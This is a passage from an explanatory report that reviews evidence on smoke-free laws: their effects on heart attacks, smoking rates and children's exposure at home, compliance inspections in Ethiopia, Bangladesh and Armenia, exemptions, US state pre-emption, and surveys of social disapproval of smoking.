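Shetty and colleagues then compared places across the United States that adopted local or state bans from 1990 to 2004 with places that did not. They used national death records, a sample of hospital admissions, and claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. They found no statistically significant short-term fall in heart attack admissions or deaths after workplace bans. Their best estimate for deaths among the elderly was a fall of 1.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects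 compatible with the data, ran from a fall of 3.0 percent to a rise of 0.2 percent, so a small benefit remains possible.

*A Nationwide Assessment of the Association of Smoking Bans and Cigarette Taxes* (Ho, Ross and colleagues, 2016) used fuller hospital records and found similar results. It compared 390 counties that banned smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars between 2001 and 2008 with 1,511 counties that had no ban. After allowing for cigarette taxes, local conditions and each county's own trend, it found no link between bans and heart attack admissions in any age group. Without those adjustments, admissions among people over 60 seemed to fall faster where there was a ban, but cigarette taxes were also higher in those counties and rose more, by 63 cents a packet against 50 cents elsewhere.

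### Why small early studies can mislead

Small studies produce extreme results in both directions. In a town that expects 40 heart attacks in six months, the count will usually fall between about 28 and 52 by chance alone. A count of 24 would be rare in any one town, but by 2014 comprehensive bans covered more than 22,000 American municipalities, according to Ho and colleagues. Among so many places, some would see a drop like Helena's even if the bans did nothing, and others would see an equally large rise. The return to normal after Helena suspended its ban would be expected whether the ban had worked or the low count had been luck.

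Chance changes in heart attack numbers bias the published evidence when medical journals report the drops but not the rises. *Myocardial Infractions*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, accuses supporters of bans of drawing attention to the places where heart attacks happened to fall. The same bias can arise without any intent to mislead, because a doctor who notices an unusually quiet year on the cardiac ward is more likely to write about it than a doctor who notices nothing unusual.

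To test how much this could matter, Shetty and colleagues used their national data to simulate all the small studies that researchers could have carried out, each comparing one place that had a ban with a few that did not. In these simulations, large increases in heart attacks after a ban were as common as large decreases like those in the published literature. An unbiased selection of small studies would therefore have included about as many large increases as large decreases.

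Frazer and colleagues accept that some studies finding no effect may never have been published. Shetty's study was published, but it is not among their 77. The Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, also listed publication bias among the weaknesses of the main heart attack studies, along with imperfect comparison groups and the difficulty of separating a ban's effect from that of other efforts to reduce smoking. It still concluded in 2010 that bans were associated with fewer heart attacks, although the estimated reductions it reviewed ranged from 6 to 47 percent.

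Later studies in Colorado found weaker results than Pueblo's 27 percent drop. A study of a ban in Greeley, another Colorado city, found no significant difference from the comparison area. A study of the later statewide law found no significant effect after adjusting for earlier local bans. Those bans may already have produced some of the benefit, so the statewide result does not prove that Pueblo's drop was due to chance.

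The largest early estimates are also hard to reconcile with the known risks of secondhand smoke. Most studies find that long-term exposure, such as living with a smoker, raises a non-smoker's risk of a heart attack by 20 to 30 percent. Ending that exposure would reduce an exposed person's risk by about 17 to 23 percent, and many people in any town are not heavily exposed. A 40 percent drop across a whole town would require something else, such as many smokers quitting at once.

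Pooled estimates are lower than Helena's. *The effects of smoke-free legislation on acute myocardial infarction*, a 2013 meta-analysis of 18 studies, found an average reduction in heart attacks of 13 percent. Earlier meta-analyses had found reductions of 17 to 27 percent. Pooling reduces the influence of any single small town, but it cannot correct for unpublished studies.

### The case for a larger effect

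Researchers who believe in larger effects can reply that the American studies tested a weak change. Shetty's main analysis concerned workplace bans that left out bars and restaurants, and many employers had restricted smoking before any law required it. The share of American workers covered by employers' rules rose from 25 percent in 1986 to 70 percent in 1993, so a law requiring the same thing could not prevent many heart attacks. A simulation cited by Shetty and colleagues estimated that making the remaining 30 percent of workplaces smoke-free would prevent about 1,500 heart attacks in the first year, less than 1 percent of the national total.

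This is a good explanation for why Italy and Scotland, where more people smoked and private restrictions were weaker, might have gained more than the United States. It does not make the 40 percent figure more credible, because that figure came from an American town.

The national studies also have weaknesses. Ho and colleagues point out that Shetty's data came from a sample of hospitals, so incomplete counts could have hidden an effect. Vander Weg and colleagues found significantly fewer heart attack admissions among Medicare patients three years after bans began, but Ho and colleagues object that the study did not account for cigarette taxes. Ho and colleagues' own method may understate the benefit of bans. If the benefit builds up slowly, a model that gives each county its own trend can attribute part of it to that trend.

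Some later studies did find effects. Nazzal and Harris (2017), in *Lower incidence of myocardial infarction after smoke-free legislation enforcement in Chile*, looked for a sudden change when Chile began enforcing a complete indoor ban in March 2013. Heart attacks in urban areas, where 80 percent of Chileans live, fell almost at once. A gradual improvement in diet or medical care would not explain such an abrupt drop.

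The scope of a ban also appears to matter. *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control policies* (Hoffman and Tan, 2015) describes a meta-analysis that linked smoke-free policies to 15 percent fewer admissions for coronary events. The reductions were greatest where the rules covered workplaces, restaurants and bars together.

If better heart care explained the decline, smokers and non-smokers should both have benefited. But in Bremen, Germany, severe heart attacks fell significantly only among non-smokers after the ban, and several other studies in the Cochrane review found the largest reductions in that group. In Greeley, however, admissions fell more among smokers.

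Smoke-free laws probably prevented some heart attacks, especially where many people had been breathing smoke at work or in bars. The early estimates of 27 and 40 percent are very unlikely to apply elsewhere. A smaller effect is more believable in a country like England, where about half of employees already worked in smoke-free places.

Studies of outcomes other than heart attacks also support the claim that the laws protect bystanders. The 2010 Cochrane review found such clear evidence of lower exposure to smoke that its 2016 update left out studies that measured only exposure. Bar workers in Dublin had better lung function after the Irish ban, although a Swedish study of hospitality workers found no such improvement. Hospital admissions for childhood asthma fell by 18 percent in Scotland and 12 percent in England. Overall, the evidence is strong that bystanders breathed less smoke, moderate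 that this prevented heart disease, and weak that it prevented most other illnesses.

### Whether the laws reduced smoking

Bajoga and colleagues, in a study described in the Cochrane review, examined 21 places with smoke-free laws, including 13 American states, four Canadian provinces and Ireland. The share of people who smoked was already falling in 18 of them before the law began. Afterwards, smoking dropped immediately in two places, Ireland and Washington state, and the decline sped up in six others. The researchers could not identify any change in the trend in the remaining 13.

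The 24 studies of smoking behaviour in the Cochrane review also had inconsistent results. In Scotland, smoking fell sharply in the three months before the ban, perhaps because smokers were preparing for it, and then went back to declining at its earlier rate. Italian researchers found a short-term reduction after the national ban of 2005, but a study covering eight years found no lasting change in the trend.

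England provides one of the clearest tests. *Effect of Smoke-Free Legislation on Adult Smoking Behaviour in England* (Lee, Glantz and Millett, 2011) used answers from 54,333 adults in a national health survey. The share who smoked fell from 25 percent in 2003 to 21 percent in 2008, and smokers went from an average of 14.1 cigarettes a day to 13.1. Both declines had begun before the law and did not speed up after it. The survey was large enough that an extra fall of one percentage point would probably have shown up. It covered only the first 18 months after the law, so a slower effect could have appeared later.

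The law did change where people smoked. In the six months before it, 36 percent of smokers said they smoked inside pubs or bars, compared with 3 percent in the six months after. The share who smoked outdoors rose from 45 to 63 percent, and fewer reported smoking at home.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the law had little effect on smoking rates because it mainly changed the rules for pubs, clubs and restaurants. Most people go to the pub only occasionally, and smokers there can easily go outside for a few minutes. A ban at work covers much more of the day, but many English workplaces already had one.

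The effects of smoking bans look larger in small places that had few earlier restrictions. *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence* (Wilson, Avila Tang and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 84 studies of tobacco policies, 29 of them about smoking bans. In the Canadian city of Saskatoon, the smoking rate fell from 24.1 to 18.2 percent within a year of a ban. In Lexington-Fayette County, Kentucky, it fell from 25.7 to 17.5 percent in 20 months. National studies in England, Scotland, Germany and the Netherlands mostly found no significant effect. In Spain, smoking was lower than expected one year after a partial ban but back to its expected level after three years.

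This difference may arise because bans reduce smoking more where people could previously smoke almost anywhere. Or the small places may be the ones where smoking happened to fall, as with the early heart attack studies. Wilson and colleagues rated the evidence that bans reduce smoking as moderate, and the evidence that higher cigarette prices do so as strong. Among young people, a 10 percent price rise reduced the share who smoked by 1 to 14 percent, depending on the study.

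Hoffman and Tan are more favourable to bans. They looked at 59 reviews of tobacco policies and concluded that smoke-free policies had some of the strongest evidence behind them, including for reducing smoking. One of those reviews found that workplace policies reduced the share of people who smoked by 3.4 percentage points. But a policy chosen by an employer differs from a law, since the employer may have adopted it because many of its staff had already quit or wanted help quitting.

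Some groups do seem to have responded to the laws. Ohio State University's *Smoking bans persuade light users to give up the habit* found that young men who smoked lightly were more likely to quit after a local ban, but found no such effect among women. In Norway, pregnant women who worked in bars and restaurants smoked less after the national ban than pregnant women in other jobs. These groups may have responded because light smokers find it easier to stop and bar staff spend whole shifts in the places the law covers.

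Even results for bar staff can be misleading. An American study found that fewer bartenders smoked after bars went smoke-free, but its researchers later concluded that non-smokers had replaced smokers in the job, so the bartenders who smoked had not necessarily given up smoking.

The evidence that smoke-free laws reduce smoking is much weaker than the evidence that they protect bystanders. The laws may have helped some people quit and sped up the decline in smoking in some places, but most national studies that account for earlier trends find little or no additional effect.

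### Bans on school grounds

Smoking bans at American schools can be used to test the effect of smoke-free laws on teenagers, who are at the age when most regular smokers start. Federal law has prohibited smoking inside school buildings since 1994. Between 1990 and 2019, thirty states and Washington, D.C., also banned it everywhere on public school grounds at all times, including in car parks and at evening football games.

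Bhatt and Hinrichs (2021), in *The Impact of Tobacco-Free School Laws on Student and Staff Smoking Behavior*, used difference-in-differences to compare states that adopted these laws with states that had not. They used one survey of nearly 187,000 high school students between 1995 and 2019, and another of about 65,000 teenagers and 71,000 school employees.

The state bans had no measurable effect on smoking by teenagers or adults, according to the Upjohn Institute's *The limits of school smoking bans*, a research summary published in November 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of American teenagers who smoked fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 4 percent in 2021. Someone making a simple before-and-after comparison could easily have credited the bans with part of that decline.

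The study does not rule out a modest effect. In the 2021 version, 21 percent of students on average had smoked in the past month. The confidence interval for the effect of a ban ran from a fall of 2.3 percentage points to a rise of 2.0, so it is possible that bans reduced student smoking by about a tenth. There was also weak evidence that fewer students smoked at school, but it was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The smaller group of teenagers in the other survey did appear to smoke less after the bans. Bhatt and Hinrichs are cautious about this result because some of those teenagers may have answered in front of a parent, or a parent may have answered for them.

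The Upjohn Institute's summary gives several possible explanations. Students and teachers may shift their smoking to before and after school. Others may secretly break the rule. The laws may also have changed little, because many school districts had banned smoking on their grounds before the state did. In that case the study compares states where every school must have a ban with states where many schools have chosen one, which is weaker evidence of what a ban achieves in a school that had none. Bhatt and Hinrichs cite research on German schools that did find that bans reduced smoking.

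*School Vaping Bans and Youth E-Cigarette Use* (Dave, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found signs that students responded to school bans by switching to smaller devices and vaping in toilets and locker rooms, where staff were less likely to catch them. Broader restrictions that covered schools, workplaces, restaurants and bars were associated with a fall in teenage vaping of 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points, mainly because fewer teenagers started.

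## Where smoke-free laws fell short: exposure measurements, inspections and exemptions

A smoke-free law can remove smoke from bars but leave some people breathing more smoke than before. A father who can no longer smoke in a bar may drink and smoke at home instead, with his children in the room. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to measure smoke in homes, which inspectors don't visit.

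### Whether bans move smoke into homes

The body breaks down nicotine within a few hours, but about half of one product, cotinine, is still there 20 hours later. Scottish researchers used cotinine to identify smokers among heart patients, and it can also show how much of other people's smoke a non-smoker has breathed. A laboratory needs only a sample of saliva or blood. The result covers smoke from every source, so a child's cotinine reflects exposure at home and in the car as well as in restaurants.

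Adda and Cornaglia (2010), in *The Effect of Bans and Taxes on Passive Smoking*, used cotinine tests to argue that American smoking bans increased non-smokers' exposure by driving smokers into private places. They compared states that changed their rules with states that did not, and added survey data on how people spend their time. The laws did not lead smokers to quit, but smokers spent less time in bars and restaurants, and cotinine rose in children who lived with smokers. Small children are rarely in bars, so a ban there could hardly change their exposure directly, and Adda and Cornaglia concluded that smokers were smoking more at home.

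An earlier version, Adda and Cornaglia's *The Effect of Taxes and Bans on Passive Smoking* (2006), reports that bans on public transport and in schools and shopping malls lowered non-smokers' cotinine, while bans in bars, restaurants and other places of recreation raised it. On average, the effects cancelled out. One possible reason is that commuters can smoke in the street before boarding a bus, whereas people who can't smoke in a bar may spend the evening smoking at home instead. Poorer people breathed more smoke after the bans and richer people breathed less. Tobacco taxes worked better, with a 10 percent tax rise lowering non-smokers' cotinine by 3 to 4 percent.

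Adda and Cornaglia also compared children in smoking households with children in other households, to remove the effect of any statewide shift in opinion against smoking. But parents who still smoke after years of public campaigns may respond less to such a shift than other people do.

A cotinine test also cannot show where someone breathed the smoke. *Public-Place Smoking Laws and Exposure to Environmental Tobacco Smoke (ETS)* (Carpenter, Postolek and Warman, 2011) used a national survey in which Canadians reported their exposure separately for each place, and compared cities that adopted smoke-free laws at different times. In cities without a law, 54 percent of adults under 65 had breathed other people's smoke inside a restaurant in the past month. A law cut that share by almost 40 percentage points, or about three-quarters, and cut exposure in bars by nearly two-thirds.

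Provinces imposed some of these laws on cities that had not passed their own. The provincial laws reduced exposure at least as much as the local ones, which makes it less likely that the results merely reflect places where people were already turning against smoking.

Carpenter and colleagues found no sign that the smoke had moved into homes. In cities without a law, households with a smoker reported about 9.5 cigarettes smoked indoors on a typical day. The best estimate was that a law reduced this number slightly, and the data make an increase of more than 0.6 cigarettes a day unlikely. But smoke did move to doorways, as the share of non-smokers who had breathed it at the entrance to a building rose by 4.7 percentage points.

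Results for cars were less clear. One Canadian survey found that, after a smoke-free law, exposure in vehicles rose by 25 to 50 percent among non-smokers who lived with a smoker. A second, larger survey did not find this increase.

*Impact of public smoking bans on children's exposure to tobacco smoke* (Nanninga, Lhachimi and Bolte, 2018) pooled 15 studies that measured children's exposure at home before and after a ban. Children were 28 percent less likely to be exposed to smoke at home after a ban. Only two studies, one from Spain and one of the two from Hong Kong, found an increase, and the Spanish result could have been due to chance.

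The average is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost none of the 15 studies had a comparison group. Smoking was already declining in many of these countries, so exposure at home would probably have fallen without the bans. Fourteen of the 15 estimates relied on what families reported, and parents may be reluctant to admit that they smoke near their children. Results also varied widely. In the three studies of older children, from Ireland, Scotland and Wales, exposure fell by only 4 percent. Still, only two of the 15 studies found a rise, and more should have if the bans had pushed a lot of smoking into homes.

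### Why the studies disagree

Adda and Cornaglia used cotinine to measure children's exposure to tobacco smoke from all sources, whereas the Canadian survey asked only about smoking inside the home "every day or almost every day". A parent who started smoking at home on Saturdays instead of at the bar would raise a child's cotinine without changing the survey answer. The main Canadian sample also consisted of adults, while the American finding was strongest for children.

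The American study used the share of a state's residents who lived under a complete ban, which did not show whether a particular child's town had one. The Canadian researchers had postal codes and could match each person to the local rule. They also counted weaker laws, which often came before a complete ban and may already have changed where people smoked.

The laws may have had different effects in different places. Smokers who live in small flats in cold climates have few alternatives to smoking in the living room, while those with a porch can step outside. Parents' attitudes also matter, since many households chose to ban smoking indoors over the same years.

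Researchers in Scotland tested schoolchildren's saliva for cotinine and also asked about smoking at home. After the ban, the children's average cotinine fell by 39 percent, while the share who reported smoke at home stayed the same. Adda and Cornaglia found a change in the opposite direction with the same kind of test, but the Scottish study is only a partial check on their result and had no comparison group.

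A large shift of smoking into homes therefore seems unlikely, at least in Canada and Britain. A smaller shift in some smokers' families is possible, and most of these surveys would have missed it.

### Driving to a bar that allows smoking

Displacement can also cause a different kind of harm from the one the law addresses. *Drunk driving after the passage of smoking bans in bars* (Adams and Cotti, 2008) found that fatal accidents involving alcohol increased in parts of the United States that banned smoking in bars, but not in the same way elsewhere.

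One suggested explanation for the rise in accidents is that some smokers drove further to drink. They might cross into the next county, where bars still allowed smoking, or look for a bar closer to home that ignored the ban. Either way, they would have a longer drive back after drinking. This is plausible, but a rise in accidents does not by itself show why the drivers were on the road.

If the explanation is right, a ban's effect on drunk driving depends partly on how large an area it covers. Smokers can drive from one town to the next in a few minutes, but most people in a large state live far from its border. MPR News' *Local smoking bans shown to increase drunk driving* (2008) reported that the study suggested a statewide ban like Minnesota's might reduce the effect. Smokers could still drive to bars within the state that kept letting customers smoke.

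### When displacement outweighs the benefit

A simple formula shows when a setting-based restriction does more harm than good:

**Change in harm = U × c × (s × h2 − h1)**

U is the amount of use in the setting before the rule, and c is the share of it that stops there. Of the use that stops, a share s moves elsewhere. Each unit of use does harm h1 in the setting and h2 in the new place. The rule therefore prevents U × c × h1 of harm in the setting, and the use that moves adds U × c × s × h2 elsewhere. The formula is the harm added minus the harm prevented, so a negative result means that total harm fell.

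As an invented example, suppose people smoke 1,000 cigarettes a week in a town's bars, and a ban stops 900 of them. Each cigarette smoked in a bar does 1 unit of harm to other people, and each one smoked in a small living room does 2. The ban therefore removes 900 units of harm from bars. If 30 percent of the stopped cigarettes move to living rooms, they add 540 units there, so total harm falls by 360. If 60 percent move, they add 1,080 units, so total harm rises by 180.

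The law raises total harm when s, the share of smoking that moves to living rooms, exceeds h1 divided by h2, which is 50 percent in this example. The share that stops in the bars, c, affects only the size of the increase or decrease. If 60 percent moves to living rooms, full compliance in the bars would raise harm by 200 units instead of 180, so stricter enforcement would make things worse.

Smoke at a doorway disperses in the open air, so h2 is low there. If a cigarette outside did a tenth of the harm of one in the bar, the ban would reduce harm even if every smoker stepped outside and smoked as much as before. The doorway smoking that Carpenter and colleagues found is therefore a much less serious objection to bans than the indoor smoking that Adda and Cornaglia inferred. When smokers drive farther to another bar, h2 also includes the risk of a crash, because that risk is part of the harm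 of smoking there.

The formula counts every cigarette smoked in a place as equally harmful, although the tenth one in a closed room affects a child differently from the first. It also leaves out the effect of people who quit because of the ban and so stop smoking at home too. It includes only harm to people nearby, which is the harm smoke-free laws are mainly meant to prevent.

### What inspectors found

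The formula also depends on c, which many governments know little about. Inspectors can count violations, but the counts depend on what they look for.

Ethiopia has required indoor public places and workplaces to be smoke-free since 2019, with no separate smoking areas. For *Compliance with smoke-free laws in hospitality venues in Ethiopia*, Deressa, Hirpa and colleagues (2025) sent observers to 1,370 hotels, restaurants, bars and nightclubs in ten cities in December 2022. The observers worked in pairs between 5 p.m. and midnight, sat like ordinary customers for about half an hour and used their phones to record what they saw. They also posed as smokers, asking the waiter for cigarettes and then where they could smoke them.

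The study found someone smoking indoors in 32 percent of the venues, and in about two-thirds of the bars and nightclubs. It also checked eight other requirements, such as removing ashtrays and keeping smokers at least ten metres from doors and windows. Only 12.8 percent of indoor venues met all eight.

Observers on a half-hour visit would miss anyone who smoked earlier or later, so the true share of venues with indoor smoking was probably higher than 32 percent. But the observers mostly visited districts with many bars and restaurants, which may not be typical of Ethiopia.

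*Compliance with smoke-free legislation in public places* (Chowdhury, Sunna and colleagues, 2023) reported on 673 public places in Sylhet, Bangladesh, including restaurants, offices, hospitals and bus terminals. The researchers saw nobody smoking in 88 percent of the indoor locations, yet rated only 11 percent as having good compliance. A place had to meet at least five of seven requirements to earn that rating, and several of those concerned no-smoking signs. The average indoor location met 53 percent of the requirements.

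The same visits could therefore produce a reported compliance rate in Sylhet of 88, 53 or 11 percent. The 88 percent figure matters most for customers' health, but it may be too high because the observers asked the person in charge for permission before looking around. The Ethiopian observers gave no warning, which is one reason not to conclude from the two studies that Bangladeshis obey the law better.

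Air monitors can detect smoke after the smoker has left. Burning tobacco produces fine particles less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, and a portable device can count them from inside a shoulder bag. In *A mixed-methods evaluation of the indoor and outdoor smoking ban*, Grigoryan, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) took one to 19 cafés and restaurants in Yerevan, the capital of Armenia, in September 2022, six months after the country banned smoking in the indoor and outdoor areas of hospitality venues.

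The researchers made 24 observations, half indoors and half outdoors. People were smoking in two of the 12 indoor areas and ten of the 12 outdoor ones. The average particle level was 41 micrograms per cubic metre, above the limit of 25 that the researchers took from WHO. That limit applies to a 24-hour average, though, and the team measured for about half an hour at a time. The average was 51 where people smoked and 34 where they did not, but with so few measurements that difference could be chance. Candles and grills also produce fine particles, so a high reading does not prove that anyone smoked. The highest reading, 1,620 micrograms, came from inside a bar that served water pipes.

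South Korea had designated smoke-free areas since 1995 but did little to punish people who smoked in them. In 2010 it allowed local governments to create more such areas and fine offenders. *Effects of municipal smoke-free ordinances on secondhand smoke exposure* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a national health survey, rather than inspections, to track the share of non-smokers who had breathed smoke indoors at work in the previous week. That share rose from 37 percent in 2005 to 49 percent in 2010, then fell to 10 percent by 2020.

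The trend changed sharply, but the researchers had only a few years of earlier data to define the old trend. A large rise in tobacco tax in 2015 probably explains part of the later decline. Exposure at home kept falling at about its earlier rate, so the Korean figures do not support the idea that smoking moved into living rooms. Kim and colleagues believe smokers moved to streets, verandas and the shared hallways of apartment blocks, but their survey data do not cover those places. A hallway is a worse place to smoke than a street because the neighbours have to walk through it.

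### Exemptions, smoking rooms and ventilation

Smoke-free laws don't protect people in the places they exempt, even when everyone obeys them. Many early laws let bars or casinos opt out or allowed smoking in a separate room. Naiman, Glazier and Moineddin (2011), in *Is there an impact of public smoking bans on self-reported smoking status*, compared 15 municipalities in Ontario, Canada, using surveys from 2003 and 2005. They called a ban "full" if it covered all public places and "partial" if it allowed any exemption.

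Thunder Bay went from no ban to a full one between the surveys, and the share of its residents who reported breathing smoke in public places fell by 17 percentage points. In Durham Region, which introduced a partial ban, the share fell by 9 points. Of the four other areas, which tightened an existing partial ban, only Toronto and Hamilton saw a clear improvement. Thunder Bay and Durham are single cases, so something other than the type of ban could explain the difference between them.

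Carpenter and colleagues studied many more cities and found a similar pattern. Health Canada, the federal health department, graded local laws gold, silver or bronze. A silver law had one exemption and a bronze law at least two, for places such as bars, casinos, bingo halls or bowling alleys. Even bronze laws covered restaurants, where the grade made only a modest difference to how much smoke people breathed. In bars, which some silver and bronze laws exempted, stronger laws produced clearly larger reductions.

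Exempt venues may also attract smokers from venues where smoking is banned. If only one bar on a street can allow smoking, its staff may breathe more smoke than they did before the law. In the formula, both s and h2 would then be high. Bar workers gain least from such a law, although their exposure was one of the main arguments for smoke-free laws.

A separate smoking room does not keep smoke away from everyone else. Smoky air flows out whenever someone opens the door, and waiters have to breathe it when they go in to collect glasses, which they cannot easily refuse to do if they need the job. In 2006 the US Surgeon General concluded that separating smokers, cleaning the air and ventilating buildings could not eliminate non-smokers' exposure.

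Ventilation fails because it dilutes smoke without stopping its production. If people in a room smoke at a steady rate, doubling the fresh air supply roughly halves the concentration of smoke. Reducing it by 99 percent would take about a hundred times as much air, which would be expensive to heat and unpleasant to sit in. Stronger fans also do little for the person at the next table, who breathes the smoke before it reaches the vent.

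Closing loopholes one at a time can take decades. California's 1994 law on smoke-free workplaces left 16, according to a study described in Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues (2025), *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control*. By 2018 local governments had closed an average of six, for example by restricting smoking on restaurant patios or at taxi stands. Larger, richer and more urban communities closed more, as did those with a higher share of white residents, so some Californians were much better protected than others.

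### Who enforces a ban

Most smokers never meet an inspector, so a waiter or the owner has to tell them to put the cigarette out, and both may worry about losing a customer. In Yerevan, the law made the police responsible for enforcement, with fines of about $120 for smokers and $375 to $500 for businesses. During 24 observations, Grigoryan and colleagues saw no employee ask a smoker to stop and nobody call the police. In ten cases, there were ashtrays on the tables or staff brought one when a customer asked.

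The researchers also interviewed five workers and six customers. Most opposed reporting smokers to the police, and some found the idea shameful. One worker expected an officer to laugh at him for calling about a cigarette. Most customers did not know what they were supposed to do if they saw someone smoking.

The workers said a polite reminder was usually enough indoors, but outdoors some customers objected that other cafés still let them smoke. An owner who enforces the rule alone may lose business to a neighbour who ignores it, so inspections can help owners who already want to comply. Eleven interviews, some with people the researchers already knew, can't show how common these attitudes are, but they help explain why people smoked in most of the outdoor areas and few of the indoor ones.

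Ethiopian law makes the owner or another authorised person responsible for putting up signs and keeping tobacco out. Deressa and colleagues found that, after allowing for the city and the type of venue, indoor smoking was 23 percent less common in venues with no-smoking signs and 58 percent more common in venues that sold tobacco. Staff can point to a sign when they ask a customer to stop smoking. But owners who put up signs may also be the ones who take the law seriously, so signs alone might reduce smoking less than these figures suggest.

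South Korea's experience suggests that penalties matter. Exposure to smoke at work was rising while the country did little to enforce its smoke-free areas, and it fell after local governments could impose fines. The new powers took time to have their full effect because only about half of local governments had adopted an ordinance by 2012.

### How states blocked stricter local laws

The American tobacco industry used pre-emption against smoke-free laws, as it had against stricter warnings on cigarette packets. It could persuade a state to pass a weak law that barred cities from passing stronger ones.

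The historian Sarah Milov wrote in Time in 2019 that 64 cities passed laws restricting smoking in 1974, and more than a hundred others did so over the next two years. The tobacco industry could place lobbyists in every state capital but could not easily send them to every town. In 1980 a tobacco lobbyist called pre-emptive state laws "the most effective means to counter local challenges".

In public, the tobacco industry and its allies said that a single state rule would treat businesses in different towns equally and let owners set their own policies. According to *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012), internal industry documents show that companies feared strong smoke-free laws would make smoking less acceptable and reduce cigarette sales. Bills to pre-empt local laws often appeared soon after the first towns in a state passed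 or considered a ban. Many of these bills included statewide smoking restrictions full of exemptions, so legislators could vote for something that looked like a public health law.

Between 1992 and 1998, 31 states enacted pre-emptive tobacco laws, according to federal figures that Milov cites. Most of these laws blocked stricter local rules on smoking, and some also covered advertising or sales to young people. Mowery and colleagues counted only states that blocked local smoking restrictions in government offices, private workplaces or restaurants, and found 18 at the end of 2001 and 12 ten years later. Chakraborty and colleagues looked only at workplaces and found that 18 states pre-empted local laws at some point between 1999 and 2021, 11 of them for the whole period.

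Pre-emption seems to have worked largely as the industry intended. In 2001, states with pre-emption had an average of 35 local smoking ordinances, compared with 81 in other states, but the numbers varied so much within each group that the difference could be due to chance. Chakraborty and colleagues ran a better test by following states over time, and found less local activity while pre-emption was in force. In Illinois, two localities passed smoke-free workplace laws during pre-emption, and 27 did after the state repealed it.

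An Oregon law blocked new local smoking restrictions but let towns keep the ones they already had. Non-smoking bar and restaurant workers in towns where the law had blocked restrictions had higher levels of a carcinogen found only in tobacco than those in towns with older, stricter rules. This links the state law to workers' exposure, although towns that acted early may have differed in other ways too.

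Smokers in states with pre-emption were also less likely to support smoke-free places. Mowery and colleagues suggest that a local debate, and then living under a ban, can change smokers' minds, and that pre-emption prevents both. The causation could also run the other way, since states where smokers strongly oppose bans may be more willing to pass pre-emptive laws.

Where state law blocked local smoking restrictions, some local governments passed rules for places the law did not mention, such as parks or bus stops. In 2002, Delaware became the first state to repeal such a pre-emption law, and eight others had followed by the end of 2011, though North Carolina did so only for some settings. In Kentucky and South Carolina, courts ruled that state laws widely thought to block local bans did not do so.

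States continued to block stricter local rules after the original campaign ended. Milov describes an Arkansas law, backed by the e-cigarette company Juul, that set a minimum age of 21 for buying tobacco and barred cities from adopting stricter rules on e-cigarettes. In 2026 some states still prevented local governments from passing stronger tobacco laws, according to the American Lung Association's *Laws that Prevent Stronger Local Tobacco Control Laws*.

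But pre-emption did not stop a state legislature from passing a strong law itself. By 2026, complete smoke-free laws for restaurants, bars and other workplaces covered 62.7 percent of Americans, according to America's Health Rankings, a project of the United Health Foundation. Of the 11 states that had pre-empted local workplace laws from 1999 to 2021, five covered their whole population with such laws (California, Connecticut, South Dakota, Utah and Washington) and five covered no one (Florida, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Virginia). The remaining state, North Carolina, had a strong law for restaurants and bars but not for all other workplaces, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

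## Surveys of changing norms about smoking, and the cost in stigma

A smoke-free law depends largely on whether waiters, customers and smokers think it is wrong to smoke in the places it covers. Most national studies found that the laws alone did little to get smokers to quit, but many campaigners hope that disapproval will also persuade them to. To test this, researchers have to measure disapproval, which they do mostly through surveys.

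### Measuring disapproval

Some surveys ask people whether they agree that "society disapproves of smoking". This question measures an *injunctive norm*, a belief about what other people approve of. Asking how many of someone's friends smoke measures a *descriptive norm*, a belief about what other people do. A teenager may know that adults dislike smoking and also that most of her friends smoke.

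Other surveys cover where people think smoking should be allowed. Someone who would forbid it in bars, parks and cars presumably finds it less acceptable than someone who would forbid it only in hospitals. Researchers also ask whether people allow smoking in their own homes, which reveals more than an opinion does because the household has to live with the rule.

In *Effect of increased social unacceptability of cigarette smoking*, Alamar and Glantz (2006) turned Americans' answers about where smoking should be allowed into an index of social unacceptability, then used a regression to estimate how cigarette consumption varied with the index and with price. A 1 percent change in either was associated with a similar percentage change in consumption, and the two effects were independent. They calculated that if the average person's views moved close to those of Californians, consumption would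 fall by 15 percent, the same drop as from a $1.17 increase in the cigarette tax.

The 15 percent is a projection that assumes disapproval causes people to smoke less. A fall in smoking could also cause disapproval, because people who don't smoke have less reason to want smoking allowed. The index would then rise wherever smoking fell for some other reason. The index may also partly reflect the law, since someone who has spent ten years in smoke-free restaurants may answer that smoking doesn't belong there only because nobody does it.

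*Tobacco Denormalization and Industry Beliefs among Smokers from Four Countries* (Hammond, Fong and colleagues, 2006) measured how much disapproval smokers felt and whether they later quit. The researchers interviewed 9,058 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia in late 2002, and reached about three-quarters of them again eight months later. In the first interviews, about 80 percent agreed that society disapproves of smoking, 88 percent that people important to them thought they should not smoke, and 81 percent that there were fewer and fewer places where they felt comfortable smoking.

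Smokers who felt the most disapproval had 2.6 times the odds of intending to quit, compared with those who felt the least. The difference in actual quitting was smaller, with 36 percent higher odds in the group that had felt the most disapproval. Nine percent of all those interviewed again had quit. If 8 in 100 people quit in the low-disapproval group, between 10 and 11 in 100 would quit in the high-disapproval group. Hammond and colleagues allowed for income, how heavily people smoked and whether they already intended to quit, but could not rule out some other factor that affected both disapproval and quitting. For example, a smoker with a worried husband may both feel more disapproval and get more help with quitting.

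### Support for bans in new places

Most people now support smoke-free rules well beyond offices and bars. *Public support for smoke-free policies in outdoor areas and (semi-)private places* (Boderie, Sheikh and colleagues, 2023) pooled 99 studies with 896,016 participants in 33 countries and found that support was highest for places where children are present.

| Place | Average support for a smoke-free rule |
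|---|---|
| Cars carrying children | 86% |
| Playgrounds | 80% |
| School grounds | 76% |
| Private homes | 59% |
| Cars in general | 57% |
| Parks and beaches | 53% |
| Café and restaurant terraces | 50% |
| Private balconies and similar outdoor spaces | 41% |

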